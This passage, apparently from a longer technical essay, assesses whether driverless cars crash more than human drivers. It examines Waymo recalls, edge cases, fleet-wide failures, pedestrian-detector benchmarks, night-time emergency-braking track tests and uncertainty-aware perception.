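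A police officer directing traffic poses a similar problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision at a junction. The car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An attentive human driver would probably have remembered the instruction.

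Cummings's evidence does not fully support her conclusion. A simple rule of physics could have ruled out the turn that the Cruise car predicted. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman describes a design in which a learned "doer" proposes an action and a "checker", written as conventional software, blocks anything outside set limits. The checker does not have to infer other drivers' intentions, but it does require the Prius's position and speed, so it cannot make up for bad perception.

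It also goes too far to say that these systems cannot assess their own estimates, because methods for calculating epistemic uncertainty do so, though imperfectly, and Waymo's cars sometimes request human confirmation of what they have detected. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings adds that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design" and therefore unpredictable. That is true of chatbots that choose their words partly at random. A detector normally gives the same output for the same image, but its behaviour is hard to predict because small changes in the image, such as a different sun angle, can change the output.

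Her cases show that driverless cars make some mistakes that few people would make, but not how often people make other mistakes at the same junctions.

### The heavy tail

Developers can respond to each failure by collecting examples of it and retraining the model. Koopman's 2018 talk includes a calculation of when this works. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find.

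If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once every 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The developers would need about 69 billion miles of testing to halve the rate of surprises.

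In the second case, which Koopman calls a *heavy tail*, each event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they matter. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, also treat the seemingly endless number of improbable situations as a critical obstacle to matching human safety.

Koopman's figures assume that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A learned model may do better, because examples of one oddly dressed pedestrian can help it detect others. If each fix removed a family of 100 related kinds, the same billion miles would eliminate about 63% of the surprises, and the average gap between surprises would grow to 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts part of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he writes that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

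Recent recalls also cast doubt on the assumption that a fix works once developers have identified the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

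Something similar happened with roadworks. After Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones in April and May 2026, the company updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents.

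These cases suggest that retraining can fail even when examples are plentiful. They are not evidence of a heavy tail, because school buses and roadworks are not rare. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is part of the cause, because engineers cannot easily work out which new data will remove a recurring error. If he is right, training the stages together may reduce the errors passed between them but make the remaining errors harder to correct.

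A heavy tail limits how fast the machine improves, whatever level it starts from, but even a very heavy tail would not make the machine worse than a person. Koopman acknowledges that people also meet things they have never seen before, but he thinks they usually manage by noticing that something is wrong and giving themselves time to respond.

### One model in every car

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that copies of a driving system have identical software defects, so their failures are not independent. Waymo's work-zone incidents came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on 19 April 2026 and another group on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The recall report estimated that all 3,871 vehicles had the defect.

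The best-known case of a shared failure involved too much uncertainty rather than too little. On 20 December 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco put traffic lights out. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

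Fortune (2025) reported that developers generally program self-driving cars to stop when they are uncertain. This is sensible for one car, but hundreds stopping at once can obstruct a city. In *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Axios reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

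A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If an outage raises the number of requests from 5 a minute to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo paused its service during the outage and then began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Because the cars share software, an error can affect the whole fleet, but a correction can also reach every car, whereas a city's human drivers could not all be retrained in a fortnight.

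When cars in a fleet share errors, the average number of errors does not rise for that reason alone. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious error on any day. The fleet will average one error a day whether the cars err independently or all at once. If the errors are independent, a day with more than five will come about once in five years. If the cars all err at once, there will be 1,000 errors on about one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. Sharing increases the total harm only when the errors make one another worse, as when stalled cars block an ambulance or overload the remote workers.

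The possibility of shared failures makes a fleet's good record less reassuring. A fleet that has gone two years without a shared failure may not have met the conditions that cause one.

### Nobody in the driver's seat

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that removing the human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, because existing safety standards assume human supervision. Drivers also deal with problems other than steering and braking. In February 2023, for example, a Waymo car blocked a San Francisco street because someone had not fully closed its back door, a problem a driver could have fixed in seconds.

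Companies partly replace the driver with remote assistants. Koopman says this works only if the car recognises that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, perhaps including what happened before the request, has enough time and control to solve the problem, and makes the right decision. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, so remote help is useful mainly to a car that has already stopped. It can't come in time when a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of the car.

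The fourth condition failed in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

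In this case the machine stopped correctly and sent a sensible query, and the human safeguard made the error. A human in the driver's seat is not a reliable safeguard either, since people are poor at monitoring automation.

The lack of a human to catch errors matters most when a driverless system is compared with driver assistance. It is a much weaker reason to expect more crashes than a human driver would have, because most human drivers have nobody to catch their errors either.

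### Proving safety in advance

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but a learned detector can miss a pedestrian without any such fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from a system's inadequate specification or performance.

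The standard calls a situation that exposes such a weakness a *triggering condition*. One known example is low sun that blinds a camera, which designers can address by adding another sensor or keeping the car off the road at that hour. They can't do this for conditions they haven't discovered, so they have to argue that these are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for this risk. They add that in complex systems some unknown triggering conditions "will inevitably remain".

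Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain why testing can't settle the matter. In simplified form, the failure rate on the road is

$$\lambda = \sum_i P(i)\,F(i)$$

where $P(i)$ is how often situation $i$ arises within the operational design domain, and $F(i)$ is 1 if the system breaks a safety requirement in that situation and 0 if it does not. Nobody knows $P(i)$ for every situation on a city's streets. Engineers instead measure failures on a sample of test scenes, often counting each scene equally. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for what remains unknown about the difference between the measured rate and the real one.

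For example, suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 10% of scenes with pedestrians on wet roads at night. If these pedestrian scenes make up 1% of the test set, the measured failure rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 5% of real driving, the true rate is about 0.6%, three times as high, although every measurement was correct.

The obvious alternative is to test the car over a very long distance. For a target of no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles, Koopman recommends in a 2018 talk testing for three to ten times that distance. Three times is the minimum because a car that only just missed the target would still have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a mishap. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman adds that each software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles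 driven before it. The human crash rate used for comparison is also hard to determine.

Burton and McDermid propose designing systems that can cope with surprises and continuing to check their safety after they go into service. This is reasonable, but it exposes the public to some of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

A lack of proof of safety is not evidence of danger, since the true rate may be better or worse than the measured one. By December 2025 Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, enough to learn a good deal about common crashes but much less about deaths.

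### What the machine does better

McAllister and colleagues list several limits of human drivers that a machine could overcome. Cameras, lidar and radar can cover every direction at once, and different sensors fail in different conditions. Thermal cameras, for example, can detect people through smoke. A computer can also react faster than a person, and its performance does not decline through inattention on a long journey.

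Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the brakes reduce its speed by 7 metres per second every second. If the system takes half a second to react, the car stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If a human driver takes a second and a half, the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 miles per hour. These reaction times are assumptions, but they show why faster reactions let a machine cope with more aleatoric uncertainty, since it doesn't have to predict whether a pedestrian will step out if it can stop in time afterwards.

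Quick reactions do not help if the network does not detect a person. Additional sensors may help if the model that combines their data has learned to use them.

The operator of a driverless fleet can also restrict where its cars drive. When Waymo could not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, it stopped using freeways, a restriction that no authority could easily impose on human drivers. But such limits exclude only the hazards their designers foresee, and conditions can change during a journey. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop.

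### A break-even calculation

How the advantages and failures balance out depends on how much driving takes place in situations that the machine handles badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers crash at a rate of 1 in ordinary situations and 10 in rare ones. The machine crashes at a rate of 0.2 in ordinary situations and 40 in rare ones. If rare situations make up a share $f$ of driving, the overall rates are

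$$\text{human} = (1-f) + 10f = 1 + 9f$$

$$\text{machine} = 0.2(1-f) + 40f = 0.2 + 39.8f$$

The two are equal when $30.8f = 0.8$, so the machine is worse overall only if rare situations exceed about 2.6% of driving.

| Rare share of driving | Human rate | Machine rate | Share of machine's crashes in rare situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 2.6% | 1.23 | 1.23 | 84% |
| 5% | 1.45 | 2.19 | 91% |

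In the top row, the machine has 45% fewer crashes than human drivers, but two-thirds of its crashes occur in rare situations where it is four times as dangerous as a person. A regulator could reasonably welcome the overall reduction and still object to how the crashes are distributed, particularly if those situations mostly involve pedestrians. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in overall harm only the starting point for deciding whether such cars are safe enough.

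Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and poor judgement in ambiguous scenes are reasons to expect a figure like 40, and the heavy tail is a reason to expect that figure to fall slowly. These problems would lead to different crashes, but to more crashes overall only if the rare share is large enough. Passing on single best guesses could raise the 0.2 as well, because perception can miss an indicator at any junction. This makes it the most direct argument for more crashes overall, but it is also the easiest to answer with better design. Shared errors mostly change when crashes happen, and the difficulty of proving safety in advance makes all the machine's figures uncertain but does not raise or lower them. Removing the driver adds crashes only where a person would have noticed a problem that the machine and its remote assistants miss.

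Improvements in rare situations raise the break-even share the most. Halving the machine's rate in rare situations, from 40 to 20, raises the share from 2.6% to 7.4%, while halving its rate in ordinary situations raises it only to 2.9%.

"Rare" must also mean rare in the training data, as in Koopman's definition of an edge case. A person in a yellow raincoat may be rare there but ordinary to a human driver. If the human crash rate in these situations were also 1 instead of 10, the break-even share would fall to 2%.

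The choice of roads can also distort the comparison. Suppose a fleet keeps to streets where rare situations make up 1% of driving, while the human crash rate comes from all roads, where they make up 5%. The fleet would appear to have 59% fewer crashes than human drivers, but it would have only 45% fewer than humans driving on the same streets.

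## Experiments on detecting pedestrians

The break-even calculation used invented crash rates, and no laboratory test could supply the real ones. Researchers can measure simpler things, such as how often a detector misses a person in a street photograph, or how often a car fails to brake for a dummy on a test track. Testing several detectors on the same images also helps show whether a miss came from too little signal (aleatoric uncertainty) or too few training examples (epistemic uncertainty).

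### How a detector is scored

People first draw a box around every pedestrian in a set of test images. The detector then outputs its own boxes, each with a confidence score, and the tester discards those below a chosen threshold. A remaining box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled box well enough. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, or IoU. For a detected box $D$ and a labelled box $G$, it is

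$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. Together the boxes cover 5,000 pixels and share 3,000 of them, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 15 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.45. Pedestrian tests usually require more than 0.5, so the tester would count the pedestrian as missed and the second box as a false alarm, although a car might well brake for the pedestrian on the basis of that box.

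The *miss rate* is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to find. A lower detection threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard summary, the *log-average miss rate*. The tester adjusts the threshold to give nine false-alarm rates, from 0.01 to 1 per image, and takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates.

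Even the strictest of those settings is lenient for a car, because 0.01 false alarms per image is 360 an hour at ten images a second. A car that removed these false alarms only by raising the detection threshold would miss more people than in the published results.

The most common test also leaves out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which this rule excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

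### A missed frame and a missed person

A car's cameras record many images of the same pedestrian, so missing her once may not matter. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and has a single-frame miss rate of 20%. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing her in five frames in a row, or half a second, is $0.2^5$, about 1 in 3,000. But if the misses come from something that stays the same, such as her coat, the detector could have the same 20% miss rate because it misses one person in five in every frame and never misses anyone else.

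Detection errors caused by random image noise tend to average out over several frames, but those caused by gaps in the training data do not. Tests on single images cannot separate these two kinds of error. They also leave out tracking, which can keep a person on the car's list of objects when the detector briefly misses them.

The car also has to detect the person in time. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour on a slippery road needs 22 metres to make an emergency stop, including the distance it covers during processing and a safety margin. They propose a separate miss rate for clearly visible people within that distance.

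Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine several such considerations in one score. They predict which undetected objects are on course for a collision and estimate the impact speed. They multiply the frame's score by 0.9 if the impact would do almost no harm, by 0.5 if it would probably cause serious injury, and by 0 if it would probably kill. The score also requires more accurate bounding boxes for nearby objects and penalises slow detection. These weights are judgements, but so is the choice, in an ordinary miss rate, to count a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one in the lane.

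### Distance, fog and low sun

A person twice as far away is half as tall in the image and covers a quarter as many pixels. With the camera Feifel and colleagues consider, an adult is about 190 pixels tall at 22 metres and would be 50 pixels tall at about 84 metres.

A car needs more distance to stop on a wet road, so it must detect pedestrians from farther away. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, calculates that stopping from 30 miles per hour takes about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet, with a reaction time of one second. In images from the same camera, an adult would be about 160 pixels tall at the dry-road distance and about 80 pixels tall at the wet-road distance.

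Vassilev and colleagues tested five public detectors on simulated scenes, using a stop sign instead of a pedestrian. Fog and low sun impaired detection the most, and their effect grew with distance. These conditions remove contrast before the image reaches the network, so the failures look mostly aleatoric. However, the detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, so unfamiliarity with simulated fog may also have contributed. A stop sign also has a fixed shape and colour, so the results may not apply to pedestrians.

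Designers sometimes remove detail that a detector could use. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, ran the smallest version of YOLOv8, a popular detector, on 1,000 real street images after shrinking them. In a random sample of 200 of them, it missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians. Shrinking an image from 3,840 pixels wide to 640, for example, reduces a person 60 pixels tall to 10. The uncertainty from this lost detail is aleatoric for the network, but a larger input would preserve the detail.

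Hüger also selected 200 images that showed signs of hidden, small or crowded pedestrians. The detector missed at least one such pedestrian in 98.5% of them, compared with 34% of the random images. Yet the miss rate per person was lower in the selected images, at 87.3%. This is probably because Hüger used the detector's own output to find small or crowded people, which favours images where it had already found someone. A developer who looks for hard cases this way will overlook the images in which the detector found nobody.

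### Occlusion and crowds

Feifel and colleagues list published results for ten detectors, dating from 2018 to 2022, on CityPersons, a set of daytime street images from Germany. Seven of the detectors have results for all three levels of visibility:

| Part of the person visible | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 5.8–7.3% |
| 65–90% | 8.0–13.4% |
| Less than 65% | 43.9–53.3% |

Another detector on the list, F2DNet, reached 32.6% for the least visible people. It used the same images as the others, so many of the people they missed must have been visible enough to detect. Those misses were epistemic, because a better model removed them.

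*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reported a miss rate of 27% for largely hidden pedestrians and 3% for visible ones on KITTI, another standard set of driving images. The largely hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres, compared with 13.2 for visible ones), which may explain a little of the difference in miss rate.

How often a detector misses a pedestrian depends partly on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested detectors trained on CityPersons and found that hidden hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. Someone about to step out from behind a parked car typically shows only a head and shoulders. Part of the difference arises because legs fill more of the image than a head does, so hiding them removes more information. But a head above a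 car bonnet is still good evidence of a person, so the detectors seem to have relied too heavily on legs. Training on more examples of half-hidden people might correct this. The detectors also did worse on people standing with their legs together, as people waiting at a kerb often do.

*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors on people who were 0% to 99% hidden, and detection declined as less of the person was visible. When a person is almost entirely hidden, the uncertainty is plainly aleatoric, so training can't help.

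The detector in *Repulsion Loss* (2017) missed pedestrians partly hidden by other pedestrians about as often as those partly hidden by other things. The paper calls crowding a main obstacle because nearly 60% of the partly hidden pedestrians the detector missed were overlapping another pedestrian. But such pedestrians also made up 59% (479 of 810) of the partly hidden pedestrians in the test.

Crowding itself can make a detector miss people. A detector often draws several boxes around one person, so engineers program it to keep the most confident box and delete any others that overlap it heavily. If two people stand close together, this step can delete the only box around one of them. The image showed that person and the network had responded, so the remedy is a better rule for deleting boxes. The loss matters little for braking if the car has detected the nearer person.

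### Darkness and rain

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a fairness study, provides the broadest comparison of lighting and weather. It tested eight public detectors, four designed for objects in general and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 real street images from four datasets. The table gives miss rates for adults for two detectors of each type.

| Detector | Day | Night | Dry | Rain |
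|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| YOLOX (general) | 10.8% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 27.9% | 49.7% | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 26.5% | 65.1% | 25.0% | 45.1% |
| Average of all eight | 18.8% | 37.7% | 17.9% | 29.1% |

The average miss rate doubled at night, but in the same dark images, Cascade R-CNN found 93% of the adults and ALFNet found 35%. The cameras had evidently captured enough signal to detect most of the adults, so most of ALFNet's misses look epistemic. A likely cause is that researchers often train pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, which has no night images. Li and colleagues did not compare false alarms, so a more permissive threshold may account for some of Cascade R-CNN's lead, but it would not explain why that detector's miss rate rose so little at night.

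This kind of test can hardly reveal aleatoric misses, though. Annotators can label only the pedestrians they can see, so the test leaves out anyone hidden by darkness in the image. Li and colleagues also included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion.

The results for rain are mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that droplets on the camera disrupted the detectors. Droplets that hid people should have affected all eight detectors, but the performance of the general detectors hardly changed. In one US dataset with skin-tone labels, however, the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, a general detector, rose in rain from about 4% to 16% for lighter-skinned people and from about 3% to 8% for darker-skinned people. Only 277 images in the study were rainy, and fog and snow were too rare to test.

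### Children and skin tone

Li and colleagues' main finding is that the detectors missed children more often than adults. On average, they missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and the difference was significant for all eight detectors. At night the miss rate for children rose to 63.2%, although that figure is based on few children.

Children are smaller than adults, and Li and colleagues found that the people missed by all the detectors also tended to have small bounding boxes. That points to an aleatoric cause. But only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and if children are as scarce in the training data, the cause may be partly epistemic. When Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test, the gap between children and adults remained. This shows that the test's age mix did not cause the gap, but removing adults from the test did not change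 the training data.

A better check would compare people who appear equally tall in the image. A 1.1-metre child at 22 metres appears as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 34 metres. If detectors missed the child more often than the adult, size in the image alone could not explain the difference.

The finding on skin tone changed between versions of the study. In August 2023, when the study was a preprint, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) publicised gaps in detection by age and skin tone. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* reported gaps of 19.67% for age and 7.52% for skin tone, with darker-skinned people missed more often. In the final version, from 2024, the detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned pedestrians. This difference of 0.44 points is in the opposite direction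 and is not statistically significant. Three of the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. The study therefore supports a concern about children but not the widely reported concern about darker-skinned pedestrians.

The headline's reference to driverless cars was also wrong, because the researchers tested only publicly available detectors on single camera images. A driverless car may combine cameras with lidar and radar, and developers train their software on their own data. The relative difficulty of different conditions is more likely to carry over to such a car than the miss rates are.

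### Track tests of emergency braking

Track tests use the sensors and software that manufacturers sell, and they cover a car's whole approach to a pedestrian instead of one image. They test *pedestrian automatic emergency braking*, a form of driver assistance that brakes when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 car models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour in the dark while an adult dummy crossed. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise a walking person. They also varied the street lighting from none to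 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends at crosswalks.

The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester did so in only 2% of its trials, compared with 84% for the Honda CR-V and 88% for the Mazda CX-5. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low-beam headlights:

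| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

When the dummy wore black, more light generally helped. High beams on an unlit road raised the Honda's reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. We would expect this if the cameras had been getting too little signal, which is an aleatoric problem.

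The reflective strips had the opposite effect. Although they sent more light back to the cameras, neither car slowed, even at 20 lux, where both had slowed for plain black clothing. The failure looks epistemic, like the trouble Koopman's team found with yellow clothing. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments rather than a whole person, but they do not know the cause. The hardware may also be at fault, for example if reflections overwhelm the camera. However, the Subaru stopped for the strips in all but one trial, so the problem is solvable with equipment already on sale.

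Three models are a small sample, and road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow cloth, not on black. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the US motoring organisation AAA tested four newer cars with a dummy in that kind of clothing. Each car made five runs in each condition, at 25 miles per hour with low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy at night.

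| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

High-visibility clothing made almost no difference to the total, but the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with it, although by day it stopped every time for the same clothes. An average conceals this kind of persistent miss, and the Camry's record does not help a road worker who meets an Accord at night.

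Night-time braking has improved quickly. When AAA ran the same test in 2019 on earlier versions of these four cars, none braked or gave a warning in any of 16 runs.

A car can detect the dummy on the test track and still hit it. At night, the Tesla warned its driver about 25 metres from the dummy on average but braked only about 3 metres away, after the driver had lifted off the accelerator. In its one night-time collision, it gave a warning more than two seconds before impact, so it had detected the dummy but braked too late.

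Emergency braking is designed as a last resort for a car with a responsible driver, who wouldn't tolerate frequent false alarms. A driverless car has to slow down much earlier, and if it has lidar, it doesn't need headlights to measure the distance to a person. None of these track tests included a driverless car, so the Accord's result is not an estimate of how often a driverless car would miss a road worker. It does show that a manufacturer can sell a system with a serious gap in what it detects.

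Standard tests may help create such gaps. Kidd and Spivey warn that uniform dummies may encourage manufacturers to design systems narrowly around those dummies. The CR-V had earned "advanced", IIHS's second-best rating, for avoiding pedestrians at night in a test where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. In July 2026 the new Mazda CX-5 won an award that requires a good rating for pedestrian crash prevention, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). If the dummies still wear the same clothes, that rating does not show whether the car now brakes for someone wearing reflective strips.

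## Experiments on whether a driving system knows when it is uncertain

A missed or misread pedestrian is less dangerous if the car slows down anyway. For that to happen, the system has to estimate higher uncertainty when it is about to make a mistake, and the car has to respond in time. Researchers have tested both steps, but mostly on recorded images and in simulators.

### Detectors with uncertainty estimates

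An early controlled comparison, *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020), tested eight versions of RetinaNet, a camera-based object detector. Some versions learned a variance for each box, as in Kendall and Gal's method. Others used dropout, an ensemble or the spread of overlapping boxes around one object. All were trained on BDD100K, a large set of street images, and tested on other BDD100K images, KITTI and a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft.

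The table shows five of the detectors. Accuracy here is mean average precision for cars and people, a score out of 100% that rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | BDD100K | KITTI | Lyft | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no added uncertainty estimate | 40.6% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 22.0 |
| Learned variance | 41.1% | 39.2% | 6.0% | 15.0 |
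| Learned variance, merged boxes | 41.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% | 9.8 |
| Learned variance and dropout | 40.4% | 38.9% | 6.0% | 2.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 41.9% | 39.5% | 6.0% | 6.1 |

Every version of the detector failed almost completely on the Lyft images. An uncertainty estimate should at least show that a detector has become unreliable, even if it doesn't make the detector more accurate. But the class probabilities were less well calibrated on both KITTI and Lyft than on BDD100K, and on KITTI the detectors were more confident about the objects they found.

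Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about a box's position could separate real detections from false alarms. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, and only the version that merged overlapping boxes, instead of keeping the most confident one, had an error rate clearly below 48%. Position uncertainty may separate them poorly because an object can have a clear outline even when the detector misidentifies it, such as a litter bin mistaken for a child.

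For most versions, the calibration of position estimates changed little on the new images. But that test included only boxes whose overlap (IoU) with a labelled object was more than 0.7, so it left out badly placed boxes and anyone the detector missed.

Feng and colleagues concluded that dropout and ensembles did not improve the uncertainty estimates enough to justify the extra computation. They suggest that 70,000 training images had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. That explanation fits BDD100K better than Lyft, where the detectors clearly had a lot left to learn. But the extra computation does matter, because a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 5 metres between results when the detector processes 2.6 frames per second.

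The aleatoric estimates rose in conditions that make detection harder. For cars in the KITTI data, a lidar detector's uncertainty about position rose with distance (a correlation of 0.55), since fewer laser points come back from far away. A camera detector's uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with distance (0.09) but rose when something hid part of the car (0.49, compared with 0.13 for lidar). Tracking difficult conditions is useful, but it is easier than identifying individual errors.

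### A racing car that slows down

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) used an uncertainty estimate to control the speed of a real driverless racing car, which follows a track between coloured cones. A network classifies the track ahead in each camera image as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right.

The experiment compared a *random-set network* with an ordinary network and a Bayesian one. A random-set network can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium or hard left", instead of dividing it all among single classes. The experiment used 735 images for training and tuning and 184 for testing. The random-set network classified 76% of the test images correctly, the ordinary network 68% and the Bayesian network 57%.

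Another 268 test images showed fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns, none of which appeared in the training data. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these images than on normal ones, while the ordinary network's entropy tended to be low. With only a few training examples of each class, the ordinary network's entropy was below 0.5 even though about 60% of its answers were wrong. Manchingal and colleagues call the random-set network better calibrated, but they support this with entropy rather than a calibration error.

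On the car, the software adjusted the requested speed according to the network's entropy. Below 2.2, the car kept its full speed. Higher values reduced the speed in steps to 90%, 80% and 60%, and at 2.6 the software cut the throttle completely.

These thresholds are high. With seven classes, entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits, and a network that splits its probability evenly between a hard left and a hard right has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the car would approach the turn at full speed. In the tests, when the network misclassified hard right turns as easy left ones, its average entropy was 2.31 bits, which would slow the car by only a fifth.

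On a normal course, the car stayed close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, slowed briefly on more complex turns and later nearly stopped in places. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much longer and often nearly stopped. Manchingal and colleagues did not compare lap times or crashes with and without the speed rule, so their experiment shows that an uncertainty estimate can control a real car in real time, but not that this makes the car safer.

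### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews a wide range of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs such as the fallen cones. It describes significant progress, but also major obstacles to guaranteeing safety with these methods.

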